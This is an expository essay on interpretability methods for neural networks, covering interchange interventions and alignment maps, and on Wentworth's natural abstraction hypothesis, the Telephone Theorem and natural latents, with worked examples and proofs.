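Researchers can set any internal value of an artificial neural network, but most settings would put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* suggests that it may be more natural to consider only values the network actually produces. An *interchange intervention* does this by copying an internal value from one run into another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They tested whether networks that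 judge how two sentences are logically related follow a proposed set of logical steps.

A simpler task is to look at four symbols and say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Suppose we think that a particular group of neurons stores the answer for the first pair. We can test this as follows:

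1. Run the network on A A B C. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct output is "no".
2. Run it on D E F F, where the first pair does not match, and record the values of those neurons.
3. Run it on A A B C again, but replace the values of those neurons with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Now neither pair matches, so the algorithm's output changes to "yes".

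If the network's output also changes to "yes", the swap supports the hypothesis. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Some swaps don't change the output, so a network can pass them even if the chosen neurons do nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore focuses on pairs of inputs where the swap changes the answer.

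*Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to copying a value from a run that already contains a swap, and to swapping a quantity that is spread over many neurons. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method by adjusting a network until its responses to swaps match those of a chosen algorithm.

A perfect score still does not prove that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, because the test checks only the final output. In the experiment where a later step cancels a mistake, the real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the wrong model computes m = 3x and then z = (2/3)m + 3. Suppose we copy m from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1. The copied value is 8 in the real system and 12 in the wrong model, but both give z = 11. Setting m to 6 in both exposes the mistake, because the real system gives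 z = 9 and the wrong model gives z = 7.

Méloux and colleagues report that interchange accuracy detected only two flaws in the six experiments, the side effect treated as a cause and the value that never occurs naturally. Detecting the second flaw is surprising because a value copied from an ordinary run should be one that occurs naturally. Interchange accuracy also missed the cause treated as a side effect, which is equally surprising because swapping that cause should change the real system's output but not the wrong model's. The way they implemented the test may explain both results, so they are weak evidence about interchange interventions in general.

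### Maps that are too flexible

A network may spread the answer for the first pair over a whole layer, mixed with other information. In that case, researchers look for an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the layer's values into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into neuron values. Distributed alignment search, a method also from Geiger and colleagues, finds such a map by training it to make the swaps succeed. It normally allows only linear maps that work like rotations.

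If the map is trained to pass the test, the network may pass only because the map itself carries out the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. If every input leaves a different internal state, a complicated enough map can work out the inputs from the states. It can then calculate what the algorithm would do after the swap and pick an internal state that makes the network give that answer.

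Besides distinct internal states, the proof assumes that:

- one could list the possible inputs, as one can with sentences;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The last assumption excludes networks that can't do the task at all, but Sutter and colleagues also found near-perfect matches for such networks in their experiments. Two small language models, with 31 million and 70 million adjustable settings, never learned to complete a sentence with the right name, yet both appeared to follow the correct algorithm under flexible maps.

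Flexible maps also changed the conclusions about a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the answers for the two pairs were easiest to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested a particular location. The most flexible map even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on a network with random settings.

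The proof shows that a map exists, but a researcher may not find it. For one of the three algorithms tested on the task with two pairs, accuracy stayed at about 50 percent even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too simple, since the network did seem to contain the information.

### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In a language model with 410 million parameters, Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's ability, while the most flexible maps scored near 100 percent from the start. This supports the restriction to linear maps, because a test of what a network computes should give a poor result before the network has learned the task. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also perform part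 of the task themselves.

A linear map can also miss information that a network stores in another form. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but report that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Neuroscientists often fit linear maps between brain activity and models, which some critics consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

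Another safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of reading the network. This test is easy to run and would have revealed the problem here. It is less conclusive when the new cases resemble the training cases, since the flexible maps did well on new examples with familiar names.

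Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and compare its score with the trained network's, or record how accuracy rises as the map gets more complicated. Both make it easier to spot a map that does too much of the computation itself, but neither sets a limit on how complicated a map may be, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to set one. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, and otherwise some compromise between simplicity and accuracy.

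The causal abstraction error has the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues require each high-level variable to summarise its own separate group of low-level variables, and they test omitted variables and combinations of interventions. They acknowledge that someone could still design an elaborate map to pass. The error can show that a given map and high-level model fit a system, but not that they explain it well.

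Their benchmark provides little evidence about this problem, because the researchers built all the maps by hand and kept them simple. For the gas, the predators and prey, and the magnet, the simulator calculates the high-level quantities, so the map doesn't have to derive them. The same is true of the 6502, where the models at all three levels output the register contents as ordinary numbers. The benchmark can therefore test whether those numbers change correctly, but not whether a method could find the registers among 3,510 transistors, which the analyses from neuroscience failed to do.

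All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, so the results may not carry over to summaries that give probabilities, such as a weather forecast. Méloux and colleagues chose the systems, the flaws and the score themselves, and they suggest adding systems from other researchers and possibly blind tests. Most of science has no agreed answer to check a score against. A researcher can still estimate the causal abstraction error by comparing predictions with experiments, but only for interventions that are possible on the real system.

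## Why might the world itself favour some summaries?

The tests in the previous section can reject a bad summary, but somebody has to propose it first, and there are far too many possible summaries to try them all. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the world admits compact summaries and that many different minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. His introduction to the project, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), divides it into three claims:

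- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- *Convergence*: a wide range of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- *Human compatibility*: these are the summaries that people use in everyday thought and language.

"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time, or separated by many steps of cause and effect. Wentworth's example of abstractability is a sled sliding down a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. Wentworth treats abstractability and human compatibility as claims to test in the real world. He hopes to prove theorems about convergence, using experiments to find out which theorems to look for.

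In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022), Wentworth supports the idea that different learners converge on the same summaries by pointing to how quickly babies learn words. A million black or white dots can form 2^1,000,000 different pictures. A learner with no expectations about which pictures belong together would need a label, "apple" or "not apple", for almost every one. Babies need only one or two examples, so they must start with strong expectations about what a concept can be. However, those expectations could come from the human brain rather than from the world.

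Filan raised the case of whales, which people once classed as fish and biologists now class as mammals. Wentworth replied that a concept picks out a cluster of similar things, and that clusters can overlap and have unclear edges. Knowing about fish helps predict a whale's shape, and knowing about mammals helps predict its metabolism and genes. A better counterexample would be a word that confuses people whenever they use it with each other, because no two of them mean quite the same thing by it.

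The hypothesis also requires natural summaries to be distinct from one another, as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out. One observer of a spinning gear might track its speed and temperature. Another might track only the speed multiplied by the temperature, and a third the square of the speed multiplied by the temperature. If minds could choose any summary in this continuous range, they would have little reason to share concepts. Wentworth claims that they choose from a roughly discrete set, which includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures of the two.

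Wentworth's motive is AI safety. In *The Plan* (2023), he proposes to find the concepts inside an AI system, choose a good goal from among them, and redirect the system towards it. This requires a reliable translation between the system's concepts and human ones, which should be easier if the system and humans use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth (2025), in an update to *The Plan*, distinguishes two ways of studying the hypothesis. One is to start from the territory and look for properties of a physical system that make a particular summary suit it, whoever is observing. The other is to start from minds, by training several neural networks on real-world data and looking for similarities in how they represent the world. Most of his work has started from the territory. A reader of the update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how a mind is built. If so, studying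 the territory alone won't reveal them.

### What an observer can predict about a gas

The standard example of a natural summary is the energy of a gas. The molecules can be modelled as billiard balls bouncing around a box without friction. A small error in one ball's starting angle makes it hit the next ball slightly off-centre, and the error grows. Wentworth told Filan that each collision roughly doubles it. At that rate, an error of a billionth of a degree passes 90 degrees after 37 collisions, and the ball could be moving in any direction. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, so 37 collisions take a few billionths of a second.

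This rapid growth of small errors is known as *chaos*. A simple example starts with a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and deletes the first digit after the point at every step. An observer who measured the first 20 digits at the start knows only the first ten digits of the current value after ten steps, and none after 20. The current value depends on later and later digits of the starting number, and any real measurement gives only finitely many of them.

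The motion of the balls is reversible, so the original measurement still contains as much information as before. But most of it is now about combinations of large-scale features with fine details that nobody measured. *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* compares this to learning only that two secret coin flips matched, which reveals nothing about either coin on its own.

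Collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box. If an observer's measurement of the energy is off by one percent, it will still be off by that much an hour later. After a short time, these three quantities are all she can use to predict anything about the gas. Her best forecast for the velocity of a single molecule is then the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which is the most uncertain distribution that fits the gas's energy.

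*The Plan* (2023) quotes a conclusion that Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew from this example. Someone who knew the starting conditions almost perfectly and could simulate every collision could predict a particular molecule's velocity. Anyone with much less knowledge or computing power has to use the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. A somewhat cleverer observer does no better than an ordinary physicist, so both have reason to keep track of the energy.

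Filan asked why anyone would be uncertain at all if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth replied that an observer is a small part of the world. The state of her atoms can't encode the states of all the other atoms, so many different arrangements of the gas leave her with the same observations.

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* suggests that chaos is one case of a more general pattern. Suppose a function takes a million bits as input and outputs one bit, with the output for each possible input fixed in advance by a coin flip. If we know all but 50 of the input bits, 2⁵⁰ inputs are still possible, and almost exactly half of them output 1. So the 999,950 bits we know give us less than a million-billionth of a bit of information about the output.

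A majority vote behaves very differently. If each of the million bits is a vote, the 50 unknown ones can affect the result only when the known votes are within 50 of a tie. With random votes, this happens about 4 percent of the time. Almost every function is like the random function, so few quantities are unaffected by a few missing details. Those quantities are good candidates for concepts that any observer could use, though nobody has a general method for finding them.

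The gas example is convincing because energy is conserved exactly, while nearly everything else an observer might know about the gas is lost. Trees and windows are harder to explain this way, because no law of physics conserves a tree's height or a window's width.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth generalised the gas example in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two random bits. Every player passes on the first bit correctly but flips the second with probability 0.1. The chance that the second bit is wrong after t steps is (1 − 0.8ᵗ)/2, which gives:

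| Steps | Chance that the second bit is wrong | Information about the original message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.531 bits |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.320 bits |
| 5 | 0.336 | 1.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.446 | 1.008 bits |
| 20 | 0.494 | 1.0001 bits |

If each player passes on a bit with 90 percent reliability, the bit is useful to the next player but almost useless to the tenth. Over a long enough chain it disappears, and only a bit that is passed on perfectly survives in full.

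In general, let X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … be a chain in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Suppose X₁ contains a finite amount of information about X₀. The theorem is that there are functions f₁, f₂, … with two properties:

- fₜ(Xₜ) contains all the information that Xₜ has about X₀. In symbols, P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | fₜ(Xₜ)).
- fₜ(Xₜ) settles down as t grows, so its values at any two late steps are almost certain to be nearly equal.

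The proof has five steps:

1. Xₜ₊₁ comes from Xₜ without another look at X₀, so it can't contain more information about X₀. Therefore I(X₀; Xₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X₀; Xₜ).
2. Mutual information is never negative. Since it can only fall and can't go below zero, it must approach a limit. The amount still to be lost after step t therefore shrinks towards zero.
3. Let fₜ(x) be the distribution P(X₀ | Xₜ = x), which gives the probability of each original message for someone who has just received x. This function has the first property by construction.
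4. For any later step s, the information lost between t and s is I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₛ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₛ), because Xₛ adds nothing about X₀ once Xₜ is known. By the definition of mutual information, this equals the average KL divergence of fₛ(Xₛ) from fₜ(Xₜ).
5. By step 2, this loss approaches zero however much later s is. The two distributions must therefore become almost identical, which is the second property.

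If no information is lost between two steps, the average divergence is zero, so fₜ(Xₜ) = fₛ(Xₛ) with probability 1. Wentworth calls such an equation a *deterministic constraint*. In the two-bit game, a player who sees the second bit after one step can infer its original value with 90 percent confidence, but after ten steps with only 55 percent. In the limit, fₜ depends on the first bit alone, and the constraint is that this bit has the same value at every step.

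A quantity can be conserved in this sense even if it changes, as long as the change is predictable. For example, the air some distance from a hot toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if we know how much cooler, we can still work out the toaster's temperature. Unpredictable noise, such as small air currents, destroys this information.

Applying the theorem to a physical system means drawing a series of nested boundaries, called *Markov blankets*, so that whatever is inside each boundary can affect the outside only through that boundary. The boundaries around the toaster could be successive layers of air. For the gas, they are the complete states of all the molecules at successive times, and the information that survives is about energy, particle number and volume.

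Which summary is natural can depend on where one draws the boundaries. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Whether the summary preserves the cartoon or the heart rates depends on which beam the boundaries extend along. Wentworth accepted this and suggested that each summary is natural for its own region, just as the speed of a gear inside a closed box matters within the box but not to someone outside it.

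Information can also survive when every individual copy is noisy. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, each with an independent error that is typically about 1 millimetre, and then throws the original away. They copy each new piece twice in the same way and continue for ten rounds. A typical piece is then off by about 3.2 millimetres, because ten errors have accumulated, but the average of all 1,024 pieces is typically off by just under 1 millimetre. That figure stays below 1 millimetre however many rounds follow, because the errors in each new round increasingly cancel out. The average length is therefore conserved in the limit, although no single length is. Wentworth suspects that constraints of this sort always involve averaging many independent errors, but he hasn't proved it.

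### Small summaries and exponential families

Even if we know which quantities survive, the probabilities of everything else given those quantities could be too complicated to use. Wentworth hoped to deal with this by extending a theorem from classical statistics.

The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns repeated, independent measurements of the same thing. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p. After n flips, the number of heads, k, is all we need for estimating p, whether n is ten or ten million. The probability of any particular sequence of flips is

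pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1 − p)ⁿ exp(k ln(p/(1 − p))).

Apart from a scaling factor, the probability depends on p only through the exponential of the summary k times a number that depends on p. Distributions of this form belong to an *exponential family*. Normal distributions also form an exponential family, with the mean and spread of the measurements as the summary. So do the Boltzmann distributions of statistical mechanics, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The theorem shows that, under some technical conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient summary whose size stays fixed as the number of measurements grows.

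Most parts of the world are not repeated measurements of one thing. Wentworth's generalised version covers many different variables, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. Let Θ be the unknown quantities that determine the probabilities, and let G(X) be a summary of the variables X that contains all their information about Θ. If G(X) consists of far fewer numbers than there are variables, then most of the variables have exponential-family distributions:

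P(X | Θ) = exp(U(Θ) · G′(X)) × h(X) × (exceptions) / Z(Θ).

Here G′(X) is a sum of contributions from small groups of neighbouring variables, U(Θ) gives the weight of each part of that sum, h(X) doesn't depend on Θ, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exceptions involve only a small share of the variables.

Exponential families are also the maximum entropy distributions for an observer who knows only certain averages, such as the average energy. Wentworth told Filan that the theorem doesn't explain why knowing averages should matter so much. But if Θ were the information that survives at a distance, the theorem might show that the remaining detail always has a simple form, as it does in statistical mechanics. A program could then store a natural summary as a short list of quantities and weights.

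Soares objected that the theorem assumes the most important part of this conclusion. Wentworth had been treating a small Θ as enough, when the theorem requires a small G. For example, suppose a lighthouse a known distance from a straight shore flashes in random directions, and detectors on the shore record where each flash lands. The only unknown is the lighthouse's position along the shore, so Θ is a single number. Yet no short summary of the landing points keeps all their information about that position, because the points follow a Cauchy distribution, and Cauchy distributions don't form an exponential family. The theorem therefore leaves unexplained why the world so often provides a small G. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and that he had been confusing a small Θ with a small G.

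He had also hoped to prove that information at a distance meets the theorem's conditions. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that his proof was wrong, and that he thought the claim itself had an 80 percent chance of being false. The generalised theorem is still correct, but its connection to natural summaries remains a conjecture.

### What the critics found

Besides the shortage of experiments, the main criticisms in 2023 were that the theorems prove little about the hypothesis. In the Telephone Theorem, fₜ is the distribution P(X₀ | Xₜ). One reader of the original post called the result close to a tautology, because predicting X₀ from Xₜ only requires remembering what Xₜ implies about X₀, and a quantity that can only fall must eventually settle. The reader added that Wentworth wanted to find familiar quantities such as temperature or length, but the theorem gives no way to do so.

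This criticism is too harsh on the proof, which does establish that something conserved carries the surviving information. But it is right about what one can conclude from the proof. The theorem also doesn't quite match its intended use, because it describes how to summarise a distant variable to learn about a nearby one, while an abstraction normally summarises something nearby to predict distant things.

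The theorem also does not show that the surviving summary is small. If every player in the telephone game passed on a million-bit message perfectly, all million bits would survive. Wentworth had described the claim that distant information has a compact summary as basically proven. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the theorems did not establish compactness. Wentworth agreed and said that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that there would be few deterministic constraints, which he now thought was arguably untrue in general. The support for abstractability therefore comes from examples such as the gas and the sled, not from the theorem.

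#### Finite distances

People use most summaries at moderate distances, where a limit can be misleading. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. In the telephone game, a bit that flips with probability 0.001 at each step still carries 0.56 bits of information after 100 steps, but almost none after 5,000. Under the theorem the bit is lost, but it would be well worth tracking for anyone 100 steps away. The equation in step 4 of the proof holds at any distance, but it doesn't give the distance at which the limit becomes a good approximation.

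Soares made a similar objection to a later version of the theory. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth replaced the chain with information that appears in many parts of a system. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal. To find such information, one repeatedly picks a variable and replaces its value with a new one, drawn using the probabilities implied by all the other variables. Information that survives this process forever is redundant. Wentworth sketched a proof that, once the redundant information is known, variables sufficiently far along any sequence provide almost no further information about the system.

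The proof needs infinitely many variables. In the boiler example from the first section, each flat is warm 90 percent of the time when the boiler is on and 10 percent when it is off. With two flats, we can redraw the state of each in turn, given the state of the other. After ten redraws, the second flat matches its original state with probability 0.506, so almost all the information about whether the boiler was on is gone. With 1,000 flats, the share of warm ones would stay near 90 or 10 percent for longer than anyone could wait, but it would eventually drift from one to the other, so the information lasts forever only if there are infinitely many flats.

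Soares concluded that the theorem does not apply to windows, because there are only finitely many of them. He also found an infinite system in which the mutual information differs from the value that ever larger finite versions approach, so one can't assume that the theorem is approximately true of large finite systems. Wentworth confirmed both points but disagreed with Soares about how to repair the theorem. In the boiler example, 1,000 flats preserve information far better than two, which suggests that a finite version should measure how long information lasts.

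In his reply to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right approach and said they had been a main focus of his recent work. He had left the proofs rough because he didn't want to formalise a version he expected to replace. Soares complained that Wentworth's plain-English claims often went further than the rough proofs could support. One example was the statement in *The Telephone Theorem* that its results show what human abstractions are.

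#### Choosing the variables and the code

All versions of the theory start by dividing the system into variables, and a different division can change the answer. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, with small independent errors. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In that description, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

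Wentworth answered that physics favours some divisions, because things directly affect only their neighbours. It would be strange to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One critic replied that it is reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, even though these variables mix the states of all the particles. Locality probably rules out the strangest choices, but Wentworth has not shown that it leaves only one.

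Like Wentworth's first definition of abstraction, the theorems don't account for how a mind stores a summary or how hard that summary is to decode. Two minds could therefore share the same information while neither could use the other's concepts in practice. Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism and said in 2023 that the problem had become his main research topic.

#### What later work closed

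The main advance since then is the *natural latent*, a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once its value is known, and that can be worked out from any single part. These conditions apply to whatever parts one chooses, so they don't require a chain or infinitely many variables. According to Wentworth's 2025 update, a natural latent captures all the information that travels between the parts. The Telephone Theorem shows that surviving information must be conserved, but it gives no direct way to check that a proposed summary has captured all of it. Natural latents fill that gap.

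The choice of parts remains open, and the update lists the question of representation as unsolved. Wentworth also has no general method for filling in realistic low-level details from the summary alone. For a gas, natural latents could help identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables, but they would not supply the equation pV = nRT that connects them.

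## When must two observers share a concept?

Suppose Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about where a postman and a bank clerk will be each day. Alice thinks in terms of working days and days off. Bob has no such concept, but he keeps a detailed calendar of weekends, festivals and public holidays. Their predictions don't reveal this difference. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made the general problem famous: two models can agree about everything observable and still differ internally. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that Bob's concepts contain hers, whatever his are.

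The table gives the probabilities that Alice and Bob agree on. Sixty percent of days are working days.

| | Clerk at the counter | Clerk in the back office | Clerk at home | Clerk in the park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postman on his round | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Postman at the depot | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Postman at home | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Postman out fishing | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

### Mediation and redundancy

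A *latent variable* is an unobserved variable included in a model to explain what people observe. "Working day" is a latent variable in Alice's model. X₁ denotes the postman's location and X₂ the clerk's.

A latent variable satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. "Working day" satisfies this. On a working day, the clerk is equally likely to be at the counter or in the back office, regardless of where the postman is.

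A latent variable satisfies *redundancy* if one can work out its value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. "Working day" satisfies this too, since a postman who is fishing or a clerk who is in the park is enough to show that it is a day off. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. Other latent variables for the same two people satisfy only one:

| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
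|---|---|---|
| Whether it is a working day | Yes | Yes |
| The postman's exact location | Yes | No |
| Whether it is a working day, plus the result of an unrelated coin toss | Yes | No |
| A constant, which has the same value every day | No | Yes |

Real cases rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a latent variable Λ falls short. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information the parts still give about each other once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing one part. In the example, a constant has a mediation error of 0.971 bits. The postman's exact location has a redundancy error of 1 bit, because the clerk's location always leaves two equally likely places for the postman. For the temperature of a gas, both errors are small when the parts are well-separated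 regions of the gas.

### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable. The exact case has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1.
2. Suppose M has the value m. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
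3. But these are the same variable, R, so R is independent of itself. For any value r, the probability that both functions equal r is P(R = r | m) × P(R = r | m). It is also simply P(R = r | m).
4. The only numbers equal to their own squares are 0 and 1. Each value of R is therefore either certain or impossible given m, which means that M determines R.

Less formally, the mediator must contain any information that both parts carry, and a redundant variable consists entirely of such information. Bob's calendar is a mediator, so it must determine whether today is a working day, even if Bob has never considered that question.

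When the conditions hold only approximately, M determines R up to a small remaining uncertainty:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

We can derive this in three steps:

1. The uncertainty H(R | M) splits into what X₁ would remove and what it would leave: I(R; X₁ | M) + H(R | M, X₁). Extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty, so the second term is at most H(R | X₁).
2. The first term can only grow if we add X₂ to R. It is therefore at most I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂).
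3. The last of these terms is at most the uncertainty about R that remains once one knows X₂, which is H(R | X₂).

The bound is therefore the mediation error of M plus at most twice the redundancy error of R, as Wentworth and Lorell state.

The worked example is a coin with an unknown probability of landing heads, called its bias. Before the first flip, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Somebody flips the coin in two batches of 1,000, which are the parts, and records the median result of each batch (in effect, whichever side came up more often). The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

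Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. If the bias is 0.6, both batches are practically certain to have more heads than tails. If it is 0.51, the two medians agree only about 60 percent of the time. Wentworth and Lorell note that 1,000 flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, and that about 6 percent of the possible biases are that close to 0.5. For those coins the median is close to a toss-up, which would give about 0.06 bits on average over all possible biases.

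The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens the limit to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, and someone who guessed the median from the bias would be wrong about 1.3 percent of the time.

But the median doesn't determine the bias. It is also a poor mediator, because given the median, the batches still share about 2.9 bits of information. For example, a first batch with 900 heads suggests that the second will also have about 900, while a first batch with 520 heads does not. So although the median is nearly redundant, it is not a natural latent.

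### What Alice can guarantee

The theorem implies that every mediator determines a natural latent, because a natural latent is redundant. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, the least one can remember about the postman without losing any information about the clerk. It is also the largest redundant variable, because as a mediator it determines every redundant variable. It contains everything that one could learn from either person alone. If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they carry the same information even if their names or scales differ. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* derives the same three properties for the approximate case, where "determines" means that the remaining uncertainty is close to zero.

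The main result is about translation between observers. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half is the theorem above, with Bob's latent as the mediator. The "only if" half relies on Bob's freedom to choose his latent. He could choose X₁ itself, because once one knows exactly where the postman is, the clerk's location adds no information about the postman. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in this case, one can work out her latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also choose X₂, so one must be able to work out her latent from X₂ alone too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

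The "only if" half of the proof depends on letting Bob use very odd latents, such as a complete record of the postman's movements. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this by claiming only that natural latents are the most general solution "absent further constraints". If we knew that Bob had a small memory, or that his latent treated the two parts evenly, Alice might be able to guarantee a translation for other concepts too. The proof therefore does not rule out people with ordinary minds sharing concepts that are not natural latents.

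The guarantee is also limited to one direction, from Bob's latent to Alice's. If Bob's latent is the postman's exact location, he can tell whether it is a working day, but Alice can't tell from "working day" whether the postman is at the depot. Translation in both directions requires Bob's latent to be natural as well.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest two uses for the result. First, people who want to communicate could look for parts of the world with natural latents and attach words to those latents, though they would still have to find out which word goes with which latent. Second, Bob could be a future scientist. A concept that is a natural latent over two parts of the world will carry over into any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related. Scientists today could check whether a concept is a natural latent without knowing the later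 theory.

They also give a reason to expect minds to use natural latents. A mind that predicts one thing from another and can pass along only limited information would tend to keep the smallest mediator, while one that must not depend on any single observation would tend to keep redundant information. Both pressures favour the natural latent, but this argument is informal, and the theorems don't establish what Bob's mind will find convenient.

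### When natural latents exist

In the table at the start of the section, the non-zero entries form two blocks, and the rows and columns are independent within each block. The block's label is an exact natural latent. In general, an exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, always with the same result, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. If the postman occasionally worked on a public holiday, a few of the zeros would become small positive numbers and the natural latent would be only approximate.

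Sometimes there is no good natural latent at all. Suppose two friends answer yes-or-no questions. Each says "yes" half of the time, and they agree on 90 percent of questions. All four combinations of answers are possible, so no function of the first friend's answer always equals a function of the second's unless both functions are constant. The candidates are:

| Latent variable | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
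|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 |
| The first friend's answer | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| The second friend's answer | 0 | 0.469 bits |

The constant is the only redundant variable, and it does not mediate, so no exact natural latent exists. Alice might believe that the first friend decides for herself and the second copies her, with a 10 percent chance of error. Bob might believe that the second friend decides and the first copies, with the same chance of error. They make identical predictions and each has a valid mediator, but neither latent is a function of the other. Knowing Bob's latent leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

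Natural latents tend to exist when some features of a system change much more slowly than others. Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain in which, after some number of steps, one component of the state has almost certainly stayed the same while another has been thoroughly scrambled. The lasting component is an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

For example, suppose a cat lives in a house with two rooms and is equally likely to start in either. Every minute it moves to a random spot in the same room, except that with probability 0.0001 it moves to a random spot in the other room. The parts are the cat's position now and its position some time later. The candidates are a constant and the room the cat is in now.

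| Minutes between the two observations | Chance that the cat is in the same room | Redundancy error of "room" | Mediation error of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.011 bits | 0.989 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.909 | 0.438 bits | 0.562 bits |
| 20,000 | 0.509 | 1.000 bits | 0.0002 bits |

Over ten minutes, the room is an excellent natural latent. Over two weeks, the two positions are practically unrelated and the natural latent is a constant, so there is no concept to share. Over 1,000 minutes, the cat's case resembles that of the two friends, and neither candidate is good. Unlike the Telephone Theorem, the definition of a natural latent applies at any finite distance, but some distances have no good natural latent.

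Dividing a system into larger parts often helps. Consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. The rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator, but a single roll reveals very little about it. Any 999 of the rolls give nearly the same estimate, but Wentworth and Lorell's error bound for this weaker kind of redundancy grows with the number of parts, so it is poor for 1,000 of them. If the parts are instead the first 500 rolls and the last 500, each gives a reasonably precise estimate by itself. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* also uses larger parts and explains that this is harmless because one needs redundancy over only two or three parts, not every roll, to show that two observers' latents match.

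### Random latents and a mistaken proof

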